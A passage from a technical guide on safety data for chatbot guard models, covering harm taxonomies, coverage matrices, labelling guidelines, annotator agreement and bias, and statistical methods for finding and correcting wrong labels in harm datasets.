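The three kinds of gap can all apply to a single harm. For example, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot told a user that a Dutch politician was a terrorist. RealHarm classifies this as misinformation, while AILuminate would classify it as defamation. Llama Guard 2 had neither category. Another incident in the review, an Air Canada chatbot's false claims about a discount, doesn't fit well into any of AILuminate's categories.

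Le Jeune and colleagues also ran the conversations through ten moderation systems. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 8 of the 68 unsafe conversations. Llama Guard, together with a detector for attacks, flagged 29. Three general-purpose models did better when the researchers gave them the RealHarm categories: GPT-4o flagged 61, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51. GPT-4o also wrongly flagged 5 of the 68 safe versions, and Llama Guard with its detector flagged 12. (The paper's "false positive rate" divides these errors by all flagged conversations, so the counts are easier to compare.)

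The better list may not be the only reason for the improvement. The general-purpose models read each conversation as a whole, which many of the moderation systems could not do. The researchers had also drawn the categories from the same incidents, and GPT-4o had drafted the safe versions that it was later judged on. A developer can separate these effects by running one model twice on the same conversations and changing only the taxonomy in its instructions.

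Incident collections also miss some harms. RealHarm covers harm to the company that runs the chatbot, and it depends on failures that became public. It therefore leaves out severe harms that have not happened yet, such as help with a biological weapon. Le Jeune and colleagues recommend using it alongside lists based on principles.

#### Written rules: POLY-GUARD

Laws and company policies are a third source of categories. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard benchmark based on more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media. (PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, is a separate project.) The researchers used GPT-4o to help extract over 1,000 rules and group them into more than 400 risk categories. Language models with few safety restrictions wrote examples that broke each rule, and another step turned these into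 harmless examples on the same topic. The benchmark has more than 100,000 items, and the researchers tested 19 guards on it.

On rules from Instagram, the guards' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. Llama Guard's average on the same rules rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. Its score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, although the fourth version's default list covers misinformation only in elections and defamation. A guard can therefore detect harms missing from its list by generalising from related ones, but developers have to measure whether it does, because the documentation gives no reason to expect it.

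A coverage check on one version of a guard may not hold for the next. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 detected 53% of violations of rules from the EU AI Act, while Llama Guard 4 detected 4%. On rules from the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, detection fell from 60% to 3%. These declines complicate the conclusion Kang and colleagues draw from the Instagram results, that coverage broadens as a series of guards develops.

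These scores measure agreement with rules that the guards' developers mostly did not set out to enforce, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a guard is defective. An F1 score of 0.6 is lower than the 0.67 a guard would get by flagging everything, since about half the items are unsafe. Most of the policies came from Western institutions and global platforms, which limits what the benchmark can show about harms elsewhere.

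### A worked coverage matrix

A coverage matrix collects the results, with one row for each category in the outside taxonomy. In this invented example, a developer compared four outside categories with its own list and then replayed 100 harmful incidents through its refusal-trained model and guard.

| Outside category | Developer's category | Finding | Refusal / guard training items | Test items missed | Incidents missed |
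|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | Violence | Full match | 4,000 / 6,000 | 25 of 500 | 2 of 40 |
| Stalking | Privacy | Too narrow | 20 / 30 | No items | 20 of 24 |
| False voting information | Specialised advice | Filed elsewhere | 300 / 450 | 4 of 50 | 8 of 16 |
| Discrimination | None | Missing | 0 / 0 | No items | 20 of 20 |
| **Total** | | | **4,320 / 6,480** | **29 of 550** | **50 of 100** |

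The developer's test gives a miss rate of 5.3%, while the layers missed half of the incidents. For violent crime, both sources give a miss rate of 5%, which suggests that the layers work about as well on real cases as on the test prompts. The discrepancy comes from the other three rows. Stalking and discrimination account for 40 of the 50 missed incidents, but the test has no items for either.

The voting row has a miss rate of 8% on the test and 50% on the incidents, even though it has training data and test items. If the developer's rule requires only a disclaimer, as AILuminate's does, the test would pass false answers that carry one. Collecting more prompts under the same rule would not fix this, so the developer has to change the rule and relabel the items.

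To cover stalking, the developer would widen the definition of privacy and then review the 50 existing training items, some of which are probably labeled "safe". Discrimination needs a new category, new data for each layer, and probably paired prompts in the test.

The 50% does not estimate how often the layers fail in normal use, because incident collections consist of failures and their mix of harms depends on what people notice and report. With only 16 to 40 incidents per row, each row's rate is rough. The matrix is better for deciding where to look than for measuring how much harm gets through, so an empty row is worth investigating even if it has only two or three incidents.

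## Writing labelling guidelines and choosing who labels

Adding stalking to the taxonomy gives annotators a label for such requests, but they still have to recognise them. A woman who asks how to find out where her former husband lives may be planning to harass him, or she may want to avoid his street. If the labelling guidelines don't cover such a case, the label depends on which annotator gets it.

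### How a rule produces systematic errors

When a labelling rule is vague, annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement. If their judgements vary unpredictably, the labels contain random error, which extra votes can reduce. The error becomes systematic when annotators all fill a gap the same way, perhaps because they have similar backgrounds or a team lead answered the question for everyone. A mistaken rule causes systematic error more directly, because careful annotators will repeat the mistake on every item the rule covers.

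The table gives invented examples for five types of borderline request.

| Type | Faulty rule | Likely error | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Medical advice is unsafe | False refusals of ordinary questions about doses | Unsafe if following the answer could cause serious harm or delay urgent care |
| Fiction | Fiction is safe | Misses when a story contains working instructions | Judge whether the passage would work as instructions outside the story |
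| Security research | Anything about exploiting software is unsafe | False refusals of people who defend systems | Separate explaining or fixing a flaw from attacking somebody's system |
| Quoted slurs | Offensive language is unsafe | False refusals of people who report or study abuse | Separate quoting a slur from using it against someone |
| Dual-use chemistry | Safe if the user gives a legitimate purpose | Misses when the user lies | Judge how much the answer would help someone cause harm, whatever the stated purpose |

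Labelling rules based on a topic or a word tend to cause false refusals, while rules that rely on how the user frames a request tend to let harmful requests through, because anyone can claim to be a novelist or a chemistry teacher.

A short definition may not be enough to stop annotators from relying on their own judgement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts. Annotators who were asked whether they personally found each post hateful agreed 73.9% of the time. Those given a short definition of hate speech agreed no more often (72.5%), while those given detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. Detailed guidelines can therefore make annotators more consistent, but the experiment did not test whether the guidelines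 were right.

### Agreement and correctness

Projects often report agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree. The chance term, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each labelled items at random but kept their own proportions of "safe" and "unsafe". Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

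Suppose the guidelines class every question about a medicine's dose as unsafe, and two annotators label 100 medical prompts.

| | Annotator B: unsafe | Annotator B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A: unsafe** | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| **Annotator A: safe** | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 92 prompts, so pₒ is 0.92. Chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.52, so κ is 0.40 / 0.48 = 0.83, which most projects would consider very good.

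Suppose a pharmacist reviews the prompts without the guidelines and correctly finds that only six are harmful, all of them among the 36 that both annotators marked unsafe. Each annotator has mislabelled 34 of the 100 prompts. The pharmacist's κ with either annotator is only 0.17, so a project that drops people who disagree with their colleagues would drop the pharmacist, even though the pharmacist's labels are correct.

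Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If two annotators each mark 95 of 100 items safe and again agree on 92, chance agreement rises to 0.905 and κ falls to 0.16. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, one label had high raw agreement but a κ of only 0.63, because most samples fell into one class.

Raw agreement is also hard to interpret alone. Röttger and colleagues recorded 73.9% agreement for personal opinions, which corresponds to a κ of 0.20 (Fleiss' version, which handles more than two annotators). NVIDIA's figure of about 74% for Aegis2.0 could correspond to a higher or lower κ, depending on the mix of labels. A developer should report both measures along with the share of each label, and check separately whether the labels are correct.

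### What the background of annotators changes

Early evidence that the choice of annotators matters came from research on hate speech. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets then in wide research use. They used software to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The dialect correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (r = 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (r = 0.35).

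Classifiers trained on these tweets learned the pattern. One wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, but its overall accuracy was higher on the dialect, at 94% against 88%. Both measures treat the annotators' labels as correct, so when the classifier flagged an inoffensive tweet that the annotators had also wrongly marked offensive, it counted as a correct detection.

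A correlation alone can't rule out that the tweets in one dialect really were more offensive, so Sap and colleagues had new annotators label 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Annotators given the ordinary instructions judged 42.5% of the tweets in the dialect offensive to someone. The figure was 33.1% when annotators were told the dialect, and 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of all the annotators were white. The experiment still shows that instructions can change labels on the same kind of text.

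In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (r = −0.57) and slightly more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist (r = 0.09). Black and white annotators did not differ measurably in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, so balancing the team by race would not have reliably corrected those labels.

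Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) extended this work to chatbots in *DICES Dataset*. They recruited 123 people in the United States, spread across age and ethnic groups, to judge 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 each judged every conversation, whereas most projects collect three to five ratings per item. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and the rest "unsure".

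*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), an analysis of DICES ratings, found little clear difference by gender or by most ethnic categories alone, but combinations of traits mattered more. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported more safety risks than men, while among other Asian raters they reported fewer. A team balanced on each trait separately can therefore still lack combinations that affect the ratings.

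Demographic traits explain only a small part of the variation, though. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them deliberately borderline. One prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Traits therefore poorly predict how any one person will rate a prompt, but even a small average difference between groups can consistently skew a dataset if one group labels most of it.

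Experts don't necessarily agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a detailed rubric and a 90-minute calibration session, then had them rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor.

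The lowest value was for whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 because they wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. A colleague accepted a suggestion to seek professional help as enough. That colleague gave 170 responses a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences reflect incompatible clinical philosophies that better measurement can't resolve. That conclusion may be too strong for this example, since a written rule about the reminder would probably have brought the scores much closer. Somebody would still have to choose the rule, though. Three raters are also too few to show how widespread either view is among psychiatrists.

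### What a majority vote discards

Most safety datasets combine several annotators' votes on each example into one label. This erases the difference between a 2–1 vote and a unanimous one, so the model is trained to be equally confident in both.

Small panels also leave the labels of contested items partly to chance. If 30% of people would call an item unsafe, three people picked at random have about a 22% chance of producing an "unsafe" majority. A panel of 101 would almost never produce one, so its majority label would reliably leave out the minority view.

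A large majority can also disagree with the people who write the policy. Google's trust and safety experts, who define its guidelines for raters, also labelled the 350 DICES conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% only the experts considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the crowd did. This gap is striking because a single "yes" to any of the safety questions was enough for a rater's answers to count as unsafe. If the experts were right, a majority vote would have mislabelled about 105 conversations as safe, even with more than 100 raters. But the experts may have been too strict, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell.

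Averaging ratings loses information in a similar way. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 ratings for 100 prompts and had it predict individual people's ratings of 50 others. Its predictions were off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale when the example ratings were averages, and by about 20 when they were the person's own.

To recover information lost in majority voting, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted simple rules to each demographic group's labels in DICES and compared them with rules fitted to the majority's labels. For most groups, some rules picked out conversations that the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe.

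Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding these rules to the majority's so that the combined model catches whatever any group considers harmful. But each rule can only make an item more likely to count as unsafe, so although the method could catch harms the majority overlooks, it couldn't correct a majority that wrongly flags a dialect. Adding rules from every group would also probably increase false refusals.

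### Whether model labellers solve the problem

A language model can apply a long set of guidelines to every item without fatigue. In *MME-Safety*, GPT-4o matched the majority vote of human annotators on 94% of harm-severity labels (κ = 0.90), although each of the 35 annotators labelled only 20 samples. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 responses that GPT-4o had labelled, and κ was 0.64.

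The annotators for *IndicSafe* worked from guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's instructions. Comparing their labels with GPT-4o's is a fair test of whether the model applied those instructions as people would, but it could not expose a mistake in the instructions. The *MME-Safety* comparison omits any labels that the majority vote discarded.

Different models also label the same responses differently. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons, and each pair gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of them. Choosing a labelling model therefore means choosing an interpretation of the policy, even when the options are models from the same company.

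The bigger concern is that one model may make the same mistake everywhere. If three annotators are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Running one model three times lowers the error rate very little if it makes the same mistakes each time. Human annotators who share a team lead can also share mistakes, but a developer can add people from outside the team.

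None of this work measured whether model labellers' errors are more or less concentrated than people's, so the evidence doesn't show that using models removes human bias. The tweet classifiers of 2019 reproduced their annotators' bias, but they were far simpler than today's models, so we can't use them to estimate how large the effect is now. For now, a developer can use a model to label routine items and send borderline ones to people who can't see the model's label.

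### From a draft rule to a final label

A developer can catch many of these problems before full-scale labelling begins.

1. **Write the rule.** It should specify whether annotators judge the prompt, the response or the whole conversation, and give examples on both sides of the line.
2. **Pilot it on borderline items.** A random sample contains mostly easy cases, on which even a poor rule produces high agreement.
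3. **Have two groups label the pilot separately.** They should differ in something relevant to the items, such as professional knowledge or dialect, and have different leads.
4. **Sort the disagreements** into error, ambiguity and value difference.
5. **Revise the rule or keep the distribution of labels.** After a revision, both groups should label fresh items, since they may remember the old ones.

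The third step works best when the developer calculates agreement within each group as well as between groups. If κ is 0.8 within each group but 0.3 between them, each group is applying a consistent rule, but the rules differ. Low agreement both within and between groups suggests vague guidelines or careless labelling.

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish the same three sources of disagreement, and their examples from DICES show what to do about each.

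| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Annotators marked a safe response unsafe because the user's message was harmful | Clarify the task and relabel |
| Ambiguity | The chatbot changed the subject without refusing, and annotators disagreed on whether that was enough | Decide and add the case to the guidelines |
| Value difference | The chatbot suggested tea for a cough; the college-educated group called this unsafe, while people with less formal education called it safe | Keep the votes and record who chose the policy, and why |

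The boundaries are not always clear. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values, and the tea example could also be a gap in the rule on medical advice. Their count of 43,050 ratings matches all 123 recruits, so it apparently includes the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. Some apparent differences of interpretation may therefore be careless work. Asking a few annotators to explain their votes is a useful check, though people can't always report their reasons accurately.

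### One rule or a record of disagreement

Röttger and colleagues call guidelines prescriptive when annotators must apply one specified belief, and descriptive when annotators give their own. They consider neither approach better in general, but warn that a dataset is hard to use for either purpose if its creators don't choose between them.

The case for prescriptive guidelines is that a guard model must pass or block each request, and users should get the same treatment for the same request. Written rules also let outsiders see and challenge the policy. They make disagreement between annotators useful for quality control, because each dispute points to an annotator's mistake or a gap in the guidelines. With descriptive labelling, it is hard to tell a mistake from a sincere belief. Descriptive labelling is also expensive, because representing a population's views on each item takes dozens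 or hundreds of annotators.

The case for recording disagreement is that a single rule hides the choice of whose view counts, and can exclude people whom the policy affects but who had no part in writing it. Individual votes show which items labellers disagree on, so a developer can train a model to be less certain about those items. The votes also preserve evidence that the rule may be wrong, which a prescriptive project can lose by retraining every labeller who objects.

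For safety layers, prescriptive rules make more sense where a wrong answer could cause severe harm, such as detailed help with a chemical weapon. Descriptive labels suit matters such as profanity or dark humour, where a product could reasonably offer different settings. Even a prescriptive project should collect some judgements from people who haven't read the guidelines, as the pharmacist's review did. It should also store every vote with the version of the rule it was based on, so that when the rule changes, the developer can find and relabel only the affected items.

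## Finding wrong labels in harm datasets

Better guidelines improve future labels, but many developers start from a public dataset that is already labelled, and few can afford to recheck every label. Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments rated for toxicity, cost 1.5 cents per judgement to label. At that price, ten new judgements on each comment's seven labels would cost roughly $2 million. Auditors therefore use software to pick out suspicious labels and have people check some of them.

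### An audit of eleven datasets

Zhu, Wang and colleagues ran this kind of software on 11 datasets in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2024). They built seven from Civil Comments, one for each label, and the other four from BeaverTails, SafeRLHF (also from Peking University) and Anthropic's two collections. The software flagged an average of 6.16% of labels as wrong.

| Dataset | Labels flagged |
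|---|---|
| Civil Comments: obscene | 2.22% |
| Civil Comments: sexually explicit | 2.35% |
| Civil Comments: threat | 3.95% |
| Civil Comments: insult | 4.39% |
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 4.82% |
| Civil Comments: severe toxicity | 5.40% |
| Civil Comments: identity attack | 5.74% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.46% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% |
| Anthropic red-team conversations | 12.36% |
| Anthropic harmless (HH-RLHF) | 15.11% |

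These figures are the shares the algorithm flagged, not measured error rates, because people checked only samples from some of the datasets. The two highest figures are also partly due to how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. They split each pair of conversations in HH-RLHF and labelled the less harmful one "harmless", even if both were harmful. When they kept the pairs together, the algorithm flagged 5.4%, which would lower the overall average to about 5.3%.

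They also split the red-team conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the whole conversation's label. One flagged exchange was labeled harmful, though the user only asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. The harm was probably elsewhere in the conversation.

### How the algorithm works

The method needs no training and no correct labels to start from. It has five steps.

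1. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The algorithm finds each text's nearest neighbours and compares their labels with its own.
3. From the pattern of agreement, it estimates a noise transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label.
4. It ranks the items under each recorded label by how well they agree with their neighbours, and flags those at the bottom.
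5. It replaces the flagged labels.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts, of which 6,000 are truly safe and 4,000 truly unsafe. The transition matrix consists of the four percentages in this table.

| True label | Recorded as safe | Recorded as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (6,000) | 95% (5,700) | 5% (300) |
| Unsafe (4,000) | 15% (600) | 85% (3,400) |

The labels are wrong for 600 of the 6,300 prompts recorded as safe (9.5%) and 300 of the 3,700 recorded as unsafe (8.1%). Ideally, the algorithm would flag the 600 "safe" labels and the 300 "unsafe" labels that agree least with those of neighbouring prompts.

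An auditor doesn't know the true labels, so the algorithm has to infer the matrix. It assumes that a text and its two nearest neighbours share one true label, and that annotators' mistakes on the three texts are independent. In this example, a single text would have the label "safe" 63.0% of the time, a text and one neighbour would both have it 55.1% of the time, and all three would have it 51.6% of the time. The last figure is 0.6 × 0.95³ + 0.4 × 0.15³. The algorithm looks for the error rates and the share of safe prompts that best reproduce frequencies like these.

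Zhu and colleagues also condense the matrix into a "credibility" score, which is 1 for perfect labels:

credibility = 1 − ‖T − I‖ / √(2K)

T is the transition matrix, I is the matrix for a dataset with no errors, K is the number of classes, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The example scores 0.89 and BeaverTails scored 0.87. The split version of HH-RLHF scored 0.50, because a harmful conversation was as likely to be labeled "harmless" as a harmless one.

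### What people found when they checked

In one check, in-house annotators relabelled 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged comments from the toxicity dataset. They judged 415 of the flagged labels wrong and 585 right, so replacing every flagged label would have created more errors than it removed. They also found 189 wrong labels among the unflagged comments.

Zhu and colleagues report that the algorithm detected 415 of the 604 errors, or 68.71%. That percentage applies only to a sample in which half the items are flagged, whereas the algorithm flagged 4.82% of the full dataset. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives a different result:

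- Wrong and flagged: 4.82% × 0.415 = 2.0% of all comments
- Wrong and unflagged: 95.18% × 0.189 = 18.0% of all comments

About 20% of the labels would then be wrong, and the algorithm would have found a tenth of them.

In a second, more favourable check, one annotator judged random samples from three datasets with the help of labels and explanations from two versions of ChatGPT. By the annotator's judgements, cleaning raised the share of correct labels from 91.0% to 95.3% for toxicity and from 89.3% to 95.9% for BeaverTails. The two checks therefore give conflicting results on whether cleaning improved the toxicity labels, and the estimates of how many were originally wrong vary widely.

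| Estimate for the toxicity labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the algorithm | 4.8% |
| Annotator assisted by ChatGPT | 9.0% |
| In-house annotators, weighted | About 20% |
| Implied by the transition matrix | 23–30% |

Part of the gap probably reflects disagreement about toxicity rather than error. A comment was recorded as toxic once about 30% of its raters called it toxic, so the label was a compromise between raters. The assisted annotator may also have deferred to the models' explanations.

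The algorithm is more convincing as a way to choose which comments people should check first. It proposed changing 903 of the 1,000 flagged comments to "toxic", and the annotators agreed on 342 of them, or 38%. If 3% of all comments were toxic but labelled "non-toxic", as Zhu and colleagues assume, someone reading "non-toxic" comments at random would find one mislabelled comment in about every 29. Under that assumption, checking the algorithm's proposed changes first cuts the reading needed to find each mislabelled comment by about 90%.

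People still need to approve each change, because the algorithm can propose bad ones. In BeaverTails, it reasonably proposed "safe" for a reply saying there is no legal way to hack Amazon for free books. But in SafeRLHF, it proposed "safe" for an answer that blamed mercury in vaccines for autism before conceding that no evidence proves the link.

### When the neighbours are wrong too

The method detects a wrong label when it differs from the labels of similar items. If annotators marked every stalking request safe, as in the example from the first section, each request's neighbours are also labelled safe and the algorithm flags none of them. The transition matrix doesn't help, because perfect agreement looks the same whether the labels are all right or all wrong.

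A partly consistent error can be worse. Suppose annotators marked 80 of 100 stalking requests "safe" and correctly marked the other 20 "unsafe". A typical request then has eight "safe" neighbours and two "unsafe" ones. The algorithm's agreement score, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.97 for a "safe" label and 0.24 for an "unsafe" one. The algorithm would flag the 20 correct labels first, and replacing them would remove the only evidence of the mistake.

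Neighbour-based cleaning therefore works best on isolated errors and can overlook the systematic ones that several layers would learn together.

### Other ways to find suspects

The alternatives differ mainly in what they compare a label with.

| Method | Compares the label with | Errors it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour-based detection | Labels on similar texts | Errors that a whole neighbourhood shares |
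| Confident learning | Predictions of a model trained on the dataset | Errors regular enough for the model to learn |
| Relabelling by language models | Another model's judgement | Errors that the other model also makes |
| Blind relabelling of a random sample | New human judgements | Rare errors, and mistakes in the guidelines |

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) is a method for finding wrong labels from a model's predicted probabilities for items it did not train on. An item is suspicious if the model gives its recorded label a low probability. Before ranking the suspicious items, the method estimates how often each true label occurs with each recorded label and adjusts the predictions accordingly.

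Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that a simpler ranking worked as well with a good language model. They fine-tuned the model on the task and sorted new items by loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded label. A label given a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.1, and one given 0.02 has a loss of 3.9. Adding confident learning to this ranking improved it little or not at all.

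They also tested the ranking on mistakes real annotators had made in tasks such as marking parts of speech in tweets. These mistakes were harder to detect than randomly altered labels, because they followed patterns in the text and the model had learned some of them. The datasets did not concern harm, but a guard model trained on systematic label errors could plausibly learn them too.

A language model that has not trained on a dataset can provide an independent check on its labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four models judge whether one text was factually consistent with another in 640 examples from four datasets. They gave each model four versions of the instructions and averaged the resulting probabilities. Two experts then judged every example where the models' combined label differed from the original, without seeing either label.

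The experts found errors in 6.2% to 21.2% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Disagreement between the models and the original label was a weak sign of error by itself, since the label was wrong in about 62% of disputed cases in one dataset but only 28% in another. When the models disagreed with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong over two thirds of the time. The experts did not review cases where the models agreed with the original label, so the study could not count cases where both were wrong.

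For harm data, an auditor should choose a model that didn't help label the dataset. GPT-4 would be a poor choice for WildGuardMix, for example, because it supplied many of the labels.

Another option is to look for items where many models' predictions differ from the label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tests this on images. In one collection, an independent human review found that 67% of the images where all 66 classifiers differed from the label were mislabeled. Safety layers trained on one flawed dataset would not expose its errors this way, because their predictions would match the wrong labels.

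### Audits of newer safety data

Recent audits check newer datasets and recheck older ones, though some examine only items whose labels a tool or model flagged as possibly wrong. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had one language model argue that a response broke a written policy, another defend the response, and a third decide. They examined cases where the system's decision differed from the human label and found several violations that the system had caught and the annotators had missed. One response in JailJudge, a jailbreak benchmark, explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs but was labeled "safe".

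These examples show that such errors exist, but not how common they are. Some may reflect a difference in policy rather than an error, because the system relied on rules from OpenAI and a five-page summary of MLCommons' 53-page standard, which the original annotators may not have used.

Another approach is to check labels while generating the data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on synthetic prompts. One model compared the generated prompts with the written policy and rewrote those that had drifted from it, and another flagged any label it could not justify. These checks can catch labels that conflict with the policy, but not errors in the policy itself or labeling errors that the checking models also make.

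*Protect* (2025) reports that many labels in public safety datasets reflected keywords rather than context. Its developers had a "teacher" model relabel the whole dataset, then checked samples of the changes. Checking changes can reveal bad corrections but not errors the teacher left in place. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling can introduce new errors.

Two audits checked more than the disputed items. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), five reviewers read every record. They changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts but made 165 corrections to more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk. A dataset can therefore be good enough to train a simple safe-or-unsafe guard but unreliable for refusal training that uses the harm category to choose a response.

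The other, *AgentDrift* (2026), reports that a manual check of 1,200 agent records, 200 from each of six categories, found 99.6% correctly labeled. The check also found that an automated reviewer had wrongly objected to many harmless records that resembled attacks. Each benchmark's own creators carried out its audit, so a misunderstanding they shared could have gone undetected.

### Running an audit

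An audit needs to establish how many labels are wrong and which ones. Auditors can estimate the number by checking a random sample, and searching for suspicious labels helps them find the specific errors.

1. Fix the version of the labelling guidelines that reviewers will apply.
2. Draw a random sample from the whole dataset, including any items that a detector has flagged.
3. Draw a separate sample of suspects, using at least two detection methods if possible.
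4. Shuffle the samples together and hide the original labels, the models' verdicts and the reason for each item's selection.
5. Have at least two people label each item independently. They should not come from the team or vendor that labelled the dataset.
6. Resolve their disagreements, setting aside those that are not errors.
7. Report the two samples separately, correct the confirmed errors, and use the lineage register to find other datasets that copied them.

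Reviewer quality matters as much as the sampling. Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier check of 1,310 film reviews that confident learning had flagged, this time with stricter controls on careless crowdworkers. The reviewers judged 769 of the labels correct, up from 585 in the earlier check.

#### How many items to check

Suppose reviewers relabel 500 random items and find 30 errors. The estimated error rate, p, is 30/500 = 6%. With n items, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

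p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 6% ± 2.1 percentage points

This gives a range of 3.9% to 8.1%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Nahum and colleagues used, avoids the approximation and gives 4.1% to 8.5%. It is the better choice for small samples or very few errors. Rearranging the formula gives the sample size for a margin of error d:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

If the expected error rate is 6%, estimating it to within two percentage points requires reviewing about 540 items, and to within one point about 2,170. These margins cover only chance variation in the sample, so the estimate can still be wrong by more if the reviewers all misread the policy.

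Suspects can't go into this calculation, because the auditor chose them as likely errors. In the toxicity check, pooling the flagged and unflagged comments would give an error rate of 30%, compared with about 20% after weighting. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own audit of 240 responses, which deliberately included extra cases where automatic judges disagreed. Checking only suspects leaves the remaining errors uncounted, so *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) recommends adding a random control group of unflagged items.

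A random sample can also miss a serious error on a rare topic. If stalking requests make up 0.5% of a dataset, a sample of 500 will contain two or three of them on average and has an 8% chance of containing none. So auditors should draw extra items from any topic that the coverage check identified as weak. If 100 random items on a topic contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the topic's error rate is below about 3%.

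Reviewers should count the errors and also read them together to look for patterns. Thirty unrelated mistakes and thirty stalking requests marked safe give the same 6% error rate, but the stalking requests suggest that annotators may have applied a wrong rule throughout the dataset.

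## Following a labelling flaw into models and tests

Random label errors in a safety test can make a model look worse than it is, while systematic errors that the model has also learned can make it look better.

### What a test with wrong labels reports

Suppose a test checks whether a guard model labels prompts correctly as safe or unsafe. The guard's true error rate is e, and a share η of the test's own labels are wrong at random. The test counts an error when the guard is wrong and the label is right, or when the guard is right and the label is wrong. If both are wrong, they agree, because there are only two possible labels, and the test counts a correct answer. So:

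measured error = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = e + η − 2eη

If the guard's true error rate e is 5% and the label error rate η is 6%, the measured error is 0.05 + 0.06 − 0.006 = 10.4%, about twice the true rate. A perfect guard would still have a measured error of 6%. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) uses the same algebra in a proof about noisy labels.

A developer who has estimated η from an audit can reverse the formula:

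e = (measured error − η) / (1 − 2η) = (0.104 − 0.06) / 0.88 = 5%

This works only if the guard's mistakes are independent of the labels' mistakes. The general formula is e + η − 2b, where b is the share of items on which the guard and the label are both wrong. If the mistakes are independent, b equals eη. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a related result, that the gap between measured and true error depends on the covariance between the model's accuracy and the label noise.

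### When the model has learned the flaw

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 60 of them wrongly labelled. In the first case, the 60 are scattered at random. In the second, they are all stalking requests labelled "safe", and the guard has learned to pass such requests because its training data has the same flaw. In both cases, the guard is wrong on 5% of the 940 correctly labelled prompts.

| | Random label errors | Learned systematic error |
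|---|---|---|
| Guard's mistakes on the 940 correctly labelled prompts | 47 | 47 |
| Guard's mistakes on the 60 mislabelled prompts | 3 | 60 |
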